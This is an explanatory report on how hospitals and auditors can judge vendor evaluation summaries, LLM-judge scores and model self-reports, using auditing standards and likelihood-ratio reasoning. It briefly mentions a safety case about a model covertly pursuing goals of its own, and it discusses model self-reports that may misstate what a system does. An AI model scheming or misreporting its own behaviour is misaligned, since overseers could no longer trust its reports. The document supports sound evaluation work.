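# When auditors and deployers can rely on AI-generated assessments, model self-reports and vendor evaluation summaries

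## What it means to rely on an assessment

An organisation that wants to use an AI system needs to know whether it is good enough, but it rarely does all the testing itself because testing takes specialist staff, suitable data and often a degree of access that only the system's maker has. Buyers, regulators and auditors therefore work largely from assessments, which are stated judgements about what a system can do, how it behaves, whether it is safe or whether it complies with some rule. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term to cover both evaluation, which measures or characterises a system, and verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. They note that people choosing a system typically use a mix of the company's own assessments and those of outsiders, and that each has a weakness. The company knows a great deal about the system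 but has an interest in the result. Outsiders have less reason to flatter the system, but they often see too little of it because developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

The developer builds the model, the vendor sells a system that runs on it, and the deployer uses that system. One company may do all three. An assessor produces an assessment, and can be a person, a firm or another AI system. An auditor is an assessor that checks claims against evidence and states a conclusion others will rely on.

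### Three kinds of source

A vendor evaluation summary is a seller's or developer's account of its own test results. The best-known form is the system card, a report that AI companies often publish with a new model, but a sales brochure with a table of scores also counts. Because the vendor ran or commissioned the tests, the summary is usually based on real observations, but the reader mostly cannot see them. Details of how companies reached the results in their system cards can be scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

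An AI-generated assessment is one in which an AI system produced all or most of the scoring, analysis or text. The system is often an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs. A person still chose the judge, wrote its instructions and selected its inputs, which may be ten thousand outputs or a single brochure. This kind of assessment is unusually easy to repeat, because anyone with the same inputs and the same judge can run it again. A second run that agrees with the first shows that the judge is consistent, but the judge could be wrong both times.

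A model self-report is a model's own statement about its behaviour, abilities, goals or past actions. The statement may not be based on any observation. A drafting system will answer when asked whether it ever invents a diagnosis, even if it has no record of its past drafts. The only way to check the answer is to look at logs or run tests.

Many documents contain more than one kind of assessment. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of tools for governing AI systems in use, covers the evaluation services of Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Because none of the three companies signs its results cryptographically, the survey classes those results as "model-graded data, not attestations", whose integrity rests on the developer's own reporting. A vendor summary with scores from an LLM judge is therefore also an AI-generated assessment, and its reader has to ask both whether the judge scored correctly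 and whether the vendor reported the scores honestly and in full. It usually helps to sort individual statements rather than whole documents, because one page can hold a measured figure, a machine's grade and a model's description of itself.

### A hospital chooses a drafting system

Take an invented hospital that wants software to draft its discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital, which medicines changed and what should follow. These letters matter: *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* links their quality to medication safety, follow-up and readmission within 30 days. The hospital sets a requirement. Of the drafts that the system writes for its own patients, no more than one in 200 may omit or misstate a change of medicine. By September its file on the leading product holds four documents:

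- The vendor's evaluation summary, with a "clinical accuracy" score of 96%. The vendor tested version 3.1 in March on records from three other hospitals, and an LLM judge did the scoring. The version now on sale is 3.2.
- A review that the purchasing office obtained by giving the vendor's documents to a general-purpose chatbot. It recommends the product "with routine oversight".
- A transcript of questions that staff put to the drafting system about itself. According to its answers, it never adds facts that are absent from the record, and it is less dependable with scanned letters.
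- An audit by an outside firm, for which the vendor paid. The auditors interviewed the vendor's staff, read its testing procedures and rescored 200 drafts that the vendor had selected. They found no material problem.

Studies of such software suggest that the hospital should worry about omissions. For *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025 without knowing which ones a doctor had written. They rated the AI's summaries about as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. Two clinicians reviewed each summary, and both trusted it for 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of ward-round records for poisoning patients, also found that AI left out more. GPT-5.1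 and a DeepSeek model made 1.45 and 1.62 omissions per record, against 0.68 for physicians, while rates of fabrication did not differ significantly.

### Relying, believing, citing and following a lead

Relying on an assessment means acting on it without repeating the work behind it. The hospital relies on the vendor's 96% accuracy figure if it installs the system because of that figure and does not measure accuracy itself.

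Relying on an assessment is different from believing it. The philosopher Richard Holton, whose view is set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, holds that relying on something only requires planning on it and working around the supposition that it will happen. A person can do that and still have doubts. A medical director can also believe the vendor without relying on it, if she is quite convinced that the drafts are good but still has a pharmacist check every one against the full record. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, describes a related attitude called acceptance. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one setting and not in another, while belief does not vary with the setting in that way. The hospital might accept the 96% for its budget but not for its safety plan.

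Most philosophers define trust as reliance plus some further factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. One common test is that trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance on something like an alarm clock can only be disappointed. A deployer does not need to settle this debate. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules for lawyers' use of AI in New York, Williams (2026) observes that the documents imposing duties on lawyers refer to verification and reliance but rarely to trust, because law regulates conduct and not attitudes.

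Citing an assessment commits the writer to very little. "The vendor reports 96% accuracy" is true even if the figure is wrong. But if the writer of the next memo leaves out "the vendor reports", the figure is presented as fact.

An assessment can also serve as a lead, a reason to look somewhere. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) distinguishes evidence that supports direct reliance from evidence that triggers further checking or redirects attention, and suggests that the right use may depend on the stakes, whether the decision can be undone and how much effort verification takes. The system's remark about scanned letters is a decent lead because the hospital can test scanned letters and base its decision on the results, so it hardly matters how the remark came about. But if the hospital tests only scanned letters, it has relied on the self-report for every other kind of record.

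### What makes reliance reasonable

Researchers who study how people use AI often count reliance as appropriate when users accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, object that this ignores why users accept or reject the advice. A user may accept a correct answer after examining the evidence, or because the interface made the answer seem certain. They ask instead whether the user has adequate grounds to rely on an output, verify it, contest it or decline to rely on it. They write about AI output in general, but their point applies to any assessment. If a hospital buys a product on the strength of a brochure and the product happens to be good, the hospital was lucky, because the brochure didn't give it adequate grounds for the purchase.

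Relying on an assessment is reasonable when the evidence available beforehand is good enough for the intended use. Auditing standards divide "good enough" into relevance and reliability. Both must be judged against a specific use, because the same report may be sufficient for one purpose and useless for another.

Whether an assessment can be relied on depends first on the claim it is used to support. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use self-driving cars as an example. California required companies to report how far their test cars drove and how often the automated mode disengaged. Ranking the companies by these figures is misleading even if every figure is accurate, because companies choose different routes, vehicles and conditions, and the state never meant the reports for comparison. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract",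 a written statement of the assumptions that connect a measurement to a claim: which capability is at issue, which outcome was measured in its place, how many opportunities for failure there were, in what setting, who recorded the data and what is being compared.

The hospital's file falls short of this standard. "Clinical accuracy" might mean that 96% of the sentences in the drafts were true, but a draft with only true sentences can still leave out the new blood thinner. Williams makes the same point about legal drafting. A reader can check an invented citation against the record, but finding an omission means redoing the work the tool was supposed to do, because nothing in the text points to what is missing. Success on a related task is not enough either. Language models have matched or beaten medical experts on certain summarising tests, but *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted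 Hospital Discharge Reports* cautions that this result does not necessarily carry over to discharge reports.

Evidence also applies to a specific configuration: the exact model version, prompts, tools, filters and settings tested. Six outside reviewers examined a safety case from Google DeepMind, a structured argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the tools, memory and guardrails around it, or whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The hospital also faces a gap, though a smaller one, between the configuration tested and the one it would use. The vendor tested version 3.1 on other hospitals' records,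 and the hospital would be running 3.2 on its own.

Reliance also depends on the assessment's date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as companies adjust models and the software around them, and they want each finding to state the conditions under which it lapses. The Dutch results of April 2025 are sound evidence about the software as it was that month, but not necessarily about later versions. An approved list can obscure these limits. As Williams reads the policy of New York's courts, approval by their technology division means that an AI tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task.

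Finally, the amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm an error could do. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, one of the documents in Williams's study, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, and less checking is allowed where earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". A missed medicine can injure a patient, so the hospital should want more evidence for discharge letters than for the minutes of a staff meeting, even when the same vendor's model writes both.

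### How far a favourable report should move a belief

Suppose that before opening the file, the hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that the product meets its requirement. Suppose also that vendor summaries are favourable for 95% of products that meet the requirement and 70% of those that don't, perhaps because the tests are easy or vendors leave out bad results. The hospital and these figures are hypothetical. Out of 100 such products, 80 meet the requirement, and 76 of those have favourable summaries. The other 20 fall short, but 14 of them also have favourable summaries. That makes 90 products with favourable summaries, of which 76 meet the requirement, so a favourable summary should raise the hospital's estimate only from 80% to about 84%.

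A harder test might instead have clinicians compare drafts with full patient records and look for missing medicines. Good products would still pass 95% of the time, but bad ones would pass only 10%.

| Result | Good products with this result (of 80) | Bad products with this result (of 20) | Chance that the product is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable vendor summary | 76 | 14 | 84% |
| Pass on the harder test | 76 | 2 | 97% |
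| Unfavourable vendor summary | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Fail on the harder test | 4 | 18 | 18% |

An assessment result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{meets requirement})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{falls short})}$$

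An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. The vendor's summary has a ratio of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, which raises the odds to 5.4 to 1. The harder test has a ratio of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, which raises them to 38 to 1. Good products do equally well in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often bad products get through. If bad products got through 95% of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the report would be worth nothing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to attempts to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. An attack method that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models yields no evidence when it fails. The table also shows that a favourable summary from the vendor hardly changes the hospital's confidence, while an unfavourable one would halve it.

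The ratio depends on the claim as well as on the test. Suppose the vendor reports 520 test drafts without a single medication error. If the hospital would accept an error rate of one in 200 but not one in 100, this result is about 14 times as likely from the acceptable product, and a probability of 80% rises to 98%. If the acceptable rate were one in 2,000 and the unacceptable rate one in 1,000, the same error-free result would have a ratio of only 1.3, making it slightly weaker evidence than the vendor's brochure. Kaur, whose formula gives these figures, stresses that the trials must be roughly independent, but drafts made from similar records are not. Small tests provide even weaker evidence. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a drafting system that researchers at Imperial College Healthcare in London built from 52 hospital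 stays, keeping nine for the test. Even if all nine drafts were flawless, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 28%.

The 70% and the 10% are guesses unless someone has measured them. A tester can sometimes measure such a figure by running the test on a system already known to be bad. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build reference models of this sort but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. The hospital could try its own test on a product it has already rejected. Two of the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case weighed its evidence in a similar way, asking whether each result was more likely if the claim was true. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they call the exercise valuable for the discipline it imposed but its outputs not directly useful. The same seems roughly true for a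 hospital. Its figures won't be precise, but estimating them gives the purchasing committee a chance to debate how often it would be reading such an assessment if the product were bad, which it may never have considered.

How much evidence is enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Under a rule that Kaur takes from decision theory, the hospital should go ahead once the odds that the product is good reach the ratio of the harm from adopting a bad product to the harm from needlessly delaying a good one. If adopting a bad product is ten times worse, the hospital needs odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. The harder test meets that threshold, but the vendor's summary does not. If adopting a bad product is a hundred times worse, neither is enough. The summary changes the decision only when the ratio is between 4 and 5.4. Below that range the hospital would have bought the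 product anyway, and above it the hospital should keep looking.

The hospital has more than one favourable document. Evidence from several documents can be combined by adding the logarithms of their likelihood ratios, each of which Charles Peirce in 1878 called a "weight of evidence". *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traces the idea and states that the weights add only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both if the claim is true and if it is false. Three independent reports, each as weak as the vendor's summary, would raise the hospital's figure from 80% to about 91%. But the chatbot that wrote the purchasing office's review had read only the vendor's documents. Given a favourable summary, it would probably have written a favourable review whether the product was good or bad, so the review's likelihood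 ratio is close to 1 and the hospital's figure stays at about 84%.

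## How reliability is judged when the test cannot be repeated

Financial auditors face the hospital's problem every year. They did not see the company make its sales and cannot have the sales repeated, so they judge the accounts from documents, many of which the company itself wrote. They follow standards on which evidence deserves more weight and what else to do when it comes from someone with an interest in the answer. They seldom calculate how likely a document would be if the accounts were wrong.

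The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees public company audits under its own standards. The main rules on evidence are ISA 500 and the PCAOB's *AS 1105*.

ISA 500 is under revision. The IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) reports that the board approved a draft in June 2026 and is taking comments until December 15. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027. Auditors would apply that text to periods beginning about 18 months after its approval, according to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB. The existing ISA 500 will therefore probably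 stay in force until 2029, along with the standards on management's written statements (ISA 580), experts (ISA 620) and service providers (ISA 402), which date from 2009 and have had only limited amendments since. Paragraph .10A, new in AS 1105, applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so it first covers the 2026 accounts of companies that report by calendar year.

### Relevance and reliability

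Evidence is relevant if it has a logical connection to the claim under test, and this can depend on where the auditor starts. *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020), the Financial Reporting Council's British version of the standard, gives the example of a company's debts to its suppliers. An auditor who suspects that the company has overstated its debts can check the ones it recorded. To find debts the company left out, the auditor has to start from unpaid invoices or the suppliers' own statements. The hospital is worried about omissions, so it has the second problem. A judge that marks each sentence of a draft true or false checks only what the draft includes. To find the missing blood thinner, somebody has to start from the patient's record and check whether the draft mentions the drug.

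The PCAOB adds that relevance depends on the timing of a test and the detail of its results. The vendor's score of 96% is not detailed enough, because it does not separate medication changes from everything else in a letter.

Both standards offer rules of thumb for judging reliability. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if the auditor obtained it directly, and if it is an original document instead of a copy. Information from inside the company is more reliable when the company has effective controls to prevent or catch errors in it. The FRC also ranks written evidence above oral evidence, but it warns that these generalisations have important exceptions. Its first example is an independent source that doesn't know the subject. The purchasing office's chatbot is such a source, because it has no stake in the sale but has never been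 given a draft or a patient record.

When auditors use information that the company produced, AS 1105 requires them to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls over both. They must also check that it is precise and detailed enough for their purpose. For the vendor's 96%, an auditor would need a list of every draft in the test, including any that the vendor dropped, with the judge's mark for each. The auditor could then add up the marks, which the PCAOB calls recalculation, or independently run the scoring again, which it calls reperformance. Recalculation would catch a wrong total but would not detect drafts that the judge had marked wrongly.

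Under AS 1105, obtaining more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for that evidence's poor quality, so more brochures would not help the hospital. The standard also allows an auditor to examine items chosen for a reason, such as unusually large payments, but not to project the results to the rest. The outside firm in the hospital's file rescored 200 drafts that the vendor had picked, so its finding of no material problem applies only to those drafts.

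The proposed ISA 500 would tighten the current standard by requiring auditors to "evaluate" the relevance and reliability of information, rather than "consider" them. The AUASB's summary of the draft lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would decide which of these matter for the procedure at hand, as the IAASB does not intend them as a checklist. Under the draft, information becomes audit evidence only after an auditor has applied some procedure to it. By that definition, the hospital has little evidence so far, because its staff have only read the vendor's summary and passed it to a chatbot.

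### Managers, specialists and service providers

The auditing standard ISA 580 requires auditors to obtain written representations from management, for instance that it has given them all the relevant records, but these are never sufficient evidence on their own for the matters they cover. The PCAOB likewise says that questioning a company's staff cannot by itself support a conclusion that a control works. According to the FRC, asking questions may well turn up evidence of an error, but the answers alone ordinarily cannot show that there is none. For example, a vendor engineer's admission that the software omits medicines is important evidence, but an auditor would still need to test a denial.

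A written representation has some value because of who signs it. ISA 580 requires it to come from managers who are responsible for the accounts and know the matters in question, and a manager who signs a false letter can face consequences. The drafting system's statement that it never adds facts lacks this assurance because the system is not responsible for anything.

Specialists, such as an actuary who values a pension fund or a geologist who estimates an oil reserve, are a harder case because the auditor often lacks the skills to follow their work. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) acknowledges that the auditor may not have complete access to the work either. ISA 620 covers experts whom the auditor engages, and ISA 500 covers those who work for the company. Both require the auditor to evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity.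 The competence must be in the relevant specialty, because an actuary who knows property insurance may know little about pensions. According to the FRC's text, an expert employed by the company is ordinarily no more likely to be objective than its other employees.

Under AS 1105, the auditor then examines the specialist's work by testing any company data the specialist used and evaluating whether the important assumptions are reasonable and the methods suit the purpose. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence when the specialist's work matters more to the conclusion, when the company has more power over the specialist's judgement, or when the specialist is less skilled.

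On a plain reading, an LLM judge is not a specialist of this kind, because the PCAOB defines a specialist as a person or firm. On that reading, scores from the vendor's judge are information that the company produced, and the auditor has to test their accuracy and completeness. That seems right, because the vendor chose the judge, wrote its instructions and kept the output, with no separate professional involved.

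The same organisation can be a neutral source in one case and a hired expert in another. In the FRC's example, an actuarial firm publishes mortality tables for general use and also calculates one client's pension liability. Any single user is less able to influence the tables because the firm made them for everyone. Similarly, a laboratory that publishes a benchmark for anyone to use is a neutral source, but it becomes a hired expert if a vendor commissions it to test one product.

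The last of these rules concerns outsourcing. When a company pays another firm to run its payroll, the company's auditor may have no way to inspect that firm's systems. The payroll firm therefore hires its own auditor to write one report that all its customers' auditors can use. ISA 402 distinguishes a type 1 report, which covers the design of controls at a given date, from a type 2 report, which also covers whether the controls worked over a period. American accountants call such reports SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports. SOC 1 reports cover controls that affect customers' accounts, while SOC 2 reports cover security and, if the firm chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity.

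Under ISA 402, the customer's auditor must consider whether the provider's auditor was competent and independent, whether the report covers the right period, and whether its tests are relevant to the claim at issue. The auditor must also find out which controls the report assumes the customer will operate. For example, a report on the drafting system might assume that a doctor reads every letter before it goes out, so its assurance would not apply on a ward where nobody does. The report may also leave out the provider's subcontractors, which for an AI product may include the company that built the model. Vendors of AI products often offer buyers a SOC 2 report, which can be good evidence of how the vendor protects patient records but would usually contain nothing about missing medicines.

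### Paragraph .10A, step by step

Companies often give their auditors documents that came from somewhere else, such as bank records, shipping papers and purchase orders. Because the company has handled these documents, they are less independent as evidence than they may appear. When the information is electronic, the auditor follows paragraph .10A of AS 1105 and first finds out who supplied it and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes the company made. The auditor then either tests whether the company modified the information and evaluates the effect of any changes, or tests the company's controls over handling it.

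Audit firms found the second step unclear. In July 2025 their industry body, the Center for Audit Quality, asked for a year's delay, reporting that member firms still had unanswered questions (CAQ, 2025). The PCAOB kept the date but softened the rule. Its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets auditors skip separate testing if there is no more than a remote possibility that someone has modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable for the audit. They must base that conclusion on the risk of a material error, the importance of the information and the results of their other work.

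Two weeks later the PCAOB's staff published three worked cases in *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025). The cases represent the staff's views and do not have the force of rules.

The first case concerns a company with many small operating expenses. Suppliers unrelated to the company send invoices as PDF files, which the company stores as received. The auditor rates the risk of error as lower, no single invoice matters much, and the process is simple and involves no alteration. The auditor concludes that harmful modification is at most a remote possibility and does no separate test.

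In the second case, the auditor compares all the company's settled sales with its record of customers' payments. That record comes from the bank through an automated feed, but the company's software converts it into another format before storing it, and the risk is moderate. Conversion could change the figures, and comparing them with sales would not reveal the change. The auditor therefore has to either compare a selection of payments with the bank statements, whose reliability the auditor has already established in auditing cash, or test the controls over the feed and the conversion.

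In the third case, the company's tax manager downloads each jurisdiction's tax rates and types them into a system by hand, so mistakes are easy to make. But the auditor already plans to compare the rates with the tax authorities' websites while recalculating the tax bill, so no further test of the rates is necessary.

The hospital could apply the same reasoning to anything the vendor passes on. If the brochure quotes a score that the model's developer has published, the hospital can look it up, as with the tax rates. If the vendor has copied an outside laboratory's results into its own table, the case is closer to the bank feed, and the hospital should get the report directly from the laboratory. The hospital could rarely treat a test result like the small invoices, because a result that decides a purchase is not one of thousands of minor items.

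This procedure checks only whether the company altered what it received. It won't catch a vendor that commissioned five laboratory reports and forwarded only the best one, or reveal whether the laboratory ran a good test. The second limitation hardly matters for a bank statement, since the bank knows what its customers paid in.

### What regulators say about AI output

Auditors now use AI themselves, so their regulators have had to decide how its output can count as evidence. On March 30, 2026, the FRC published what it described as the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). The next day, Hinks (2026) reported in *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* that people remain accountable for the quality of an audit whatever tools they use.

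The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) identifies three risks: the output may be deficient, an auditor may misuse a sound output, or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even when the tool works and staff follow instructions. Misuse is easy to miss because the tool may work exactly as intended. In the FRC's example, a tool searches contracts for leases and summarises any it finds. An auditor who mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts will not look for other obligations in them.

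The FRC accepts that AI output can serve as audit evidence, and auditors must then evaluate both its quantity and its quality. An AI tool can examine every transaction where a person would have sampled a few dozen, but its result for each one may be less conclusive. The FRC doubts that auditors can always weigh quantity against quality numerically, and leaves this to professional judgement, provided the firm does not overstate how persuasive the output is. It also allows a firm to accept a higher risk of faulty output if the audit as a whole would still be less likely to reach a wrong conclusion than with the alternatives. A firm needs some idea of how often the tool is wrong to make that argument honestly.

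Confidence in a tool can come from its design, from certification (the firm's own process for confirming that the tool works), from training and rules for staff, and from human review. More of one can justify less of another. Reviewers may check less if a tool has consistently done well in testing and staff know how to use it, but they may need to check more if staff write their own prompts, because central testing is then less informative. The FRC assumes that firms will certify a tool for a particular use, so a tool that passed for summarising board minutes would need to be reassessed before it was used to search contracts. It also warns that fine-tuning a model (training it further on the firm's own data) can undermine any reliance on the vendor's testing.

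The IAASB has so far avoided rules specific to AI. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) explains that principles will hold up better under rapid change than rules about particular technologies. The board is also issuing four guides, which add no requirements, on managing the quality of AI tools. The first has been published, and the board's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* schedules the others for 2027.

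All this guidance is for audit firms and the tools they control. A firm can inspect its own tool's design, test it and hold back an update, but the hospital can do none of this with the vendor's LLM judge. It can only train its own staff and have people review the drafts, which are two of the FRC's four ways to gain confidence.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The layperson cannot redo the experts' work and may not understand it. Goldman identified five kinds of evidence that might still be available: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Auditors consider much the same evidence when they evaluate a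 specialist. Goldman had human experts in mind, and some of these kinds of evidence work much less well for an AI assessor.

Arguments are the weakest evidence of reliability. A novice often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but Goldman thought the novice might at least notice which expert answers the other's objections. He was wary of quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. Language models can produce them on either side of almost any question. The hospital could ask its chatbot to write the strongest case against the product from the same documents. If that case is as convincing as the original review, then the review's persuasiveness was not evidence of the product's quality. An argument is more useful when it points to something a layperson can check, such as a named draft that leaves out a named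 medicine.

A second expert's agreement is evidence that the first is right only if the second would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. Goldman's example of worthless agreement is a guru's follower who endorses whatever the guru believes. Agreement between two chatbots that rely on the same brochure is not much better evidence.

Goldman treats credentials as a record of what qualified people thought of an expert. A medical degree is a fairly good record because the examiners tested abilities that doctors use together in practice, and because a person who can diagnose pneumonia can usually also read a drug chart. It is less safe to assume that an AI system's abilities go together in this way. A model that passes a medical examination may still fail to spot a missing medicine in a discharge letter, so that ability needs its own test. The FRC's assumption that audit firms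 will certify a tool for a particular use is consistent with this caution. For the same reason, accreditation of an AI assessor would be limited evidence of its reliability on tasks that were not tested.

The PCAOB's test for a company's specialist is whether the company can significantly affect the specialist's judgements. An AI judge has no salary or shares, but a vendor that runs its own judge can change the instructions, swap the model or repeat the scoring until it likes the answer. A human specialist might refuse to go along with that, and could lose a licence for agreeing. So the buyer needs to know the interests of whoever set up the judge and how many versions of the scoring there were.

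Track records are the most promising evidence of reliability. Goldman argued that some claims become checkable with time, so a novice who can't assess an expert's present claims may still be able to assess some past ones. For example, a layperson who can't verify an astronomer's calculation of a future eclipse can see whether it happens on the predicted day. An AI assessor can be tested without waiting. The hospital's pharmacists could collect 100 drafts that they know omit a medicine and count how many the judge flags.

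Suppose the judge flags 60. If the vendor then reports that the same judge found omissions in three of 1,000 similar drafts, and if the judge raises no false alarms, the true number is probably closer to five. That is one in 200, which is the hospital's limit, although the vendor's figure seemed well within it. Few human experts would agree to take such a test, and none could repeat it without remembering the answers. The result applies only to one judge with one set of instructions, so a new model version would need to be tested separately. The test also requires that the pharmacists can establish the correct answer without the judge.

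### Where the audit tests fail to transfer

Auditing standards assume that everyone knows what the figures mean. If a company's ledger shows that a customer owed it $5,000 on December 31, accounting rules define "owed" and determine what would make the entry false. The auditor then checks whether the claims in the accounts are true. AS 1105 sorts these claims into a few categories, such as whether an asset exists, whether the list is complete and whether the valuation is right. No comparable rules define "clinical accuracy" or "safety", so a score may not measure what its name suggests. An auditor could confirm that the vendor's 96% was authentic, covered every draft in the test and was calculated correctly, and the hospital would still not know how often the software leaves out a medicine.

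In a sense, the relevance test is meant to address this, and Lin and colleagues' evaluation contract is a way to spell out the missing connection between evidence and claim. But a financial auditor can largely take that connection for granted, because the profession worked out long ago that a bank's confirmation bears on whether the money exists. Someone assessing an AI system has to build the connection for each new claim and persuade others to accept it.

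Some figures in a company's accounts are less certain than a customer's debt because they are estimates, such as the value of a building nobody has tried to sell. When the IAASB reviewed its standard on estimates, ISA 540, respondents reported that it had strengthened audits, but they still had trouble using experts and developing their own estimates to compare with the company's (IAASB discussed the results in September 2026). A safety score is more like one of these estimates than like a cash balance, so auditors' methods for estimates transfer better. Auditors examine the data, assumptions and method behind an estimate, then check later how earlier estimates turned out. The hospital can make that later check because its pharmacists will find some of the omissions. For a claim that a model would never help someone build a weapon, there may be no outcome to check until the model has already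 helped someone build one.

It is also difficult to check an AI system's output completely. An auditor with the right software can check all of a year's transactions because they form a finite list, but there is no list of the letters that a drafting system will write next year. A sample of the hospital's past cases is a reasonable substitute while its patients, record-keeping and software stay much the same.

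Of the rules of thumb in AS 1105, the first may transfer worst to AI systems. It favours a source that is both knowledgeable and independent. Financial auditors can often find one, such as a bank, which knows exactly how much its customer has on deposit and usually gains nothing by misstating it. But the people who know most about an AI system are generally the ones who built it or are trying to sell it.

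## What a vendor's evaluation summary shows and leaves out

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes 40 rows of test scores, most of which also give scores for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, or for models from Anthropic and Google. The summary's length and many footnotes make it a good example to examine.

To produce a score, evaluators choose a claim to support, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) to stand in for it, a model configuration, a harness to run the model in, and a rule for turning answers into marks. They run the test one or more times, get a result with some uncertainty, and decide which results to publish.

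In one row, Astra scores 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for Sol. The benchmark seems to measure misleading claims a model makes about its own capabilities, since the announcement describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra made fewer such claims. A hospital might instead read 4.2% as the rate at which Astra invents facts, which is what people usually mean by hallucination. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured hallucination on knowledge questions at 51% for Astra, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

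Another row gives Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player must discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which built the benchmark, published its own results the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, so a reader can trace most of that score. The hallucination score is much harder to trace. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found "barely any details" about the test in Astra's system card, which omits even the number of test items.

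| Part of the score | Hallucination, 4.2% | ARC-AGI-3, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Astra makes fewer misleading claims about its capabilities | Astra "saturates" the benchmark |
| Benchmark | Internal; number of items unpublished | Puzzle games, 25 of them public |
| Configuration | Best result at any effort setting | "High" effort setting |
| Harness | Not in the announcement | OpenAI's preferred settings, according to a footnote |
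| Scoring rule | Not in the announcement | Efficiency of play, relative to humans |
| Number of runs | Not in the announcement | Not stated |
| Uncertainty | None given | None given |
| Other results | No scores for other companies' models | ARC Prize published the other settings |

Before using a score, a reader needs to know the claim, the benchmark and the scoring rule to understand what the number counts. The reader also needs the configuration and the harness, since the buyer may run the system differently. OpenAI notes that its test results may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT. It also ran its main cybersecurity tests without Astra's production safeguards, so those scores describe a system that most customers cannot use. The version on general sale refuses to write working attacks.

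The number of runs and the uncertainty matter most when a result is close. If the hospital's vendor got 96% on 100 drafts, the true rate could be from about 90% to 98%, at 95% confidence. With 2,000 drafts, the range would be about 95% to 97%. A rival product that scored 94% might well be better in the first case but probably not in the second. Results that the vendor withheld could matter in any decision, and they are the hardest for the reader to recover.

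### How much vendors usually publish

Scores are usually published with details missing. To count these gaps, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (*Evaluation Cards*, June 2026) drew up a list of what should accompany a score, based on a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations. They then built software that gathers results from public databases and leaderboards, identifies when different names refer to the same model, and flags missing details. It covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

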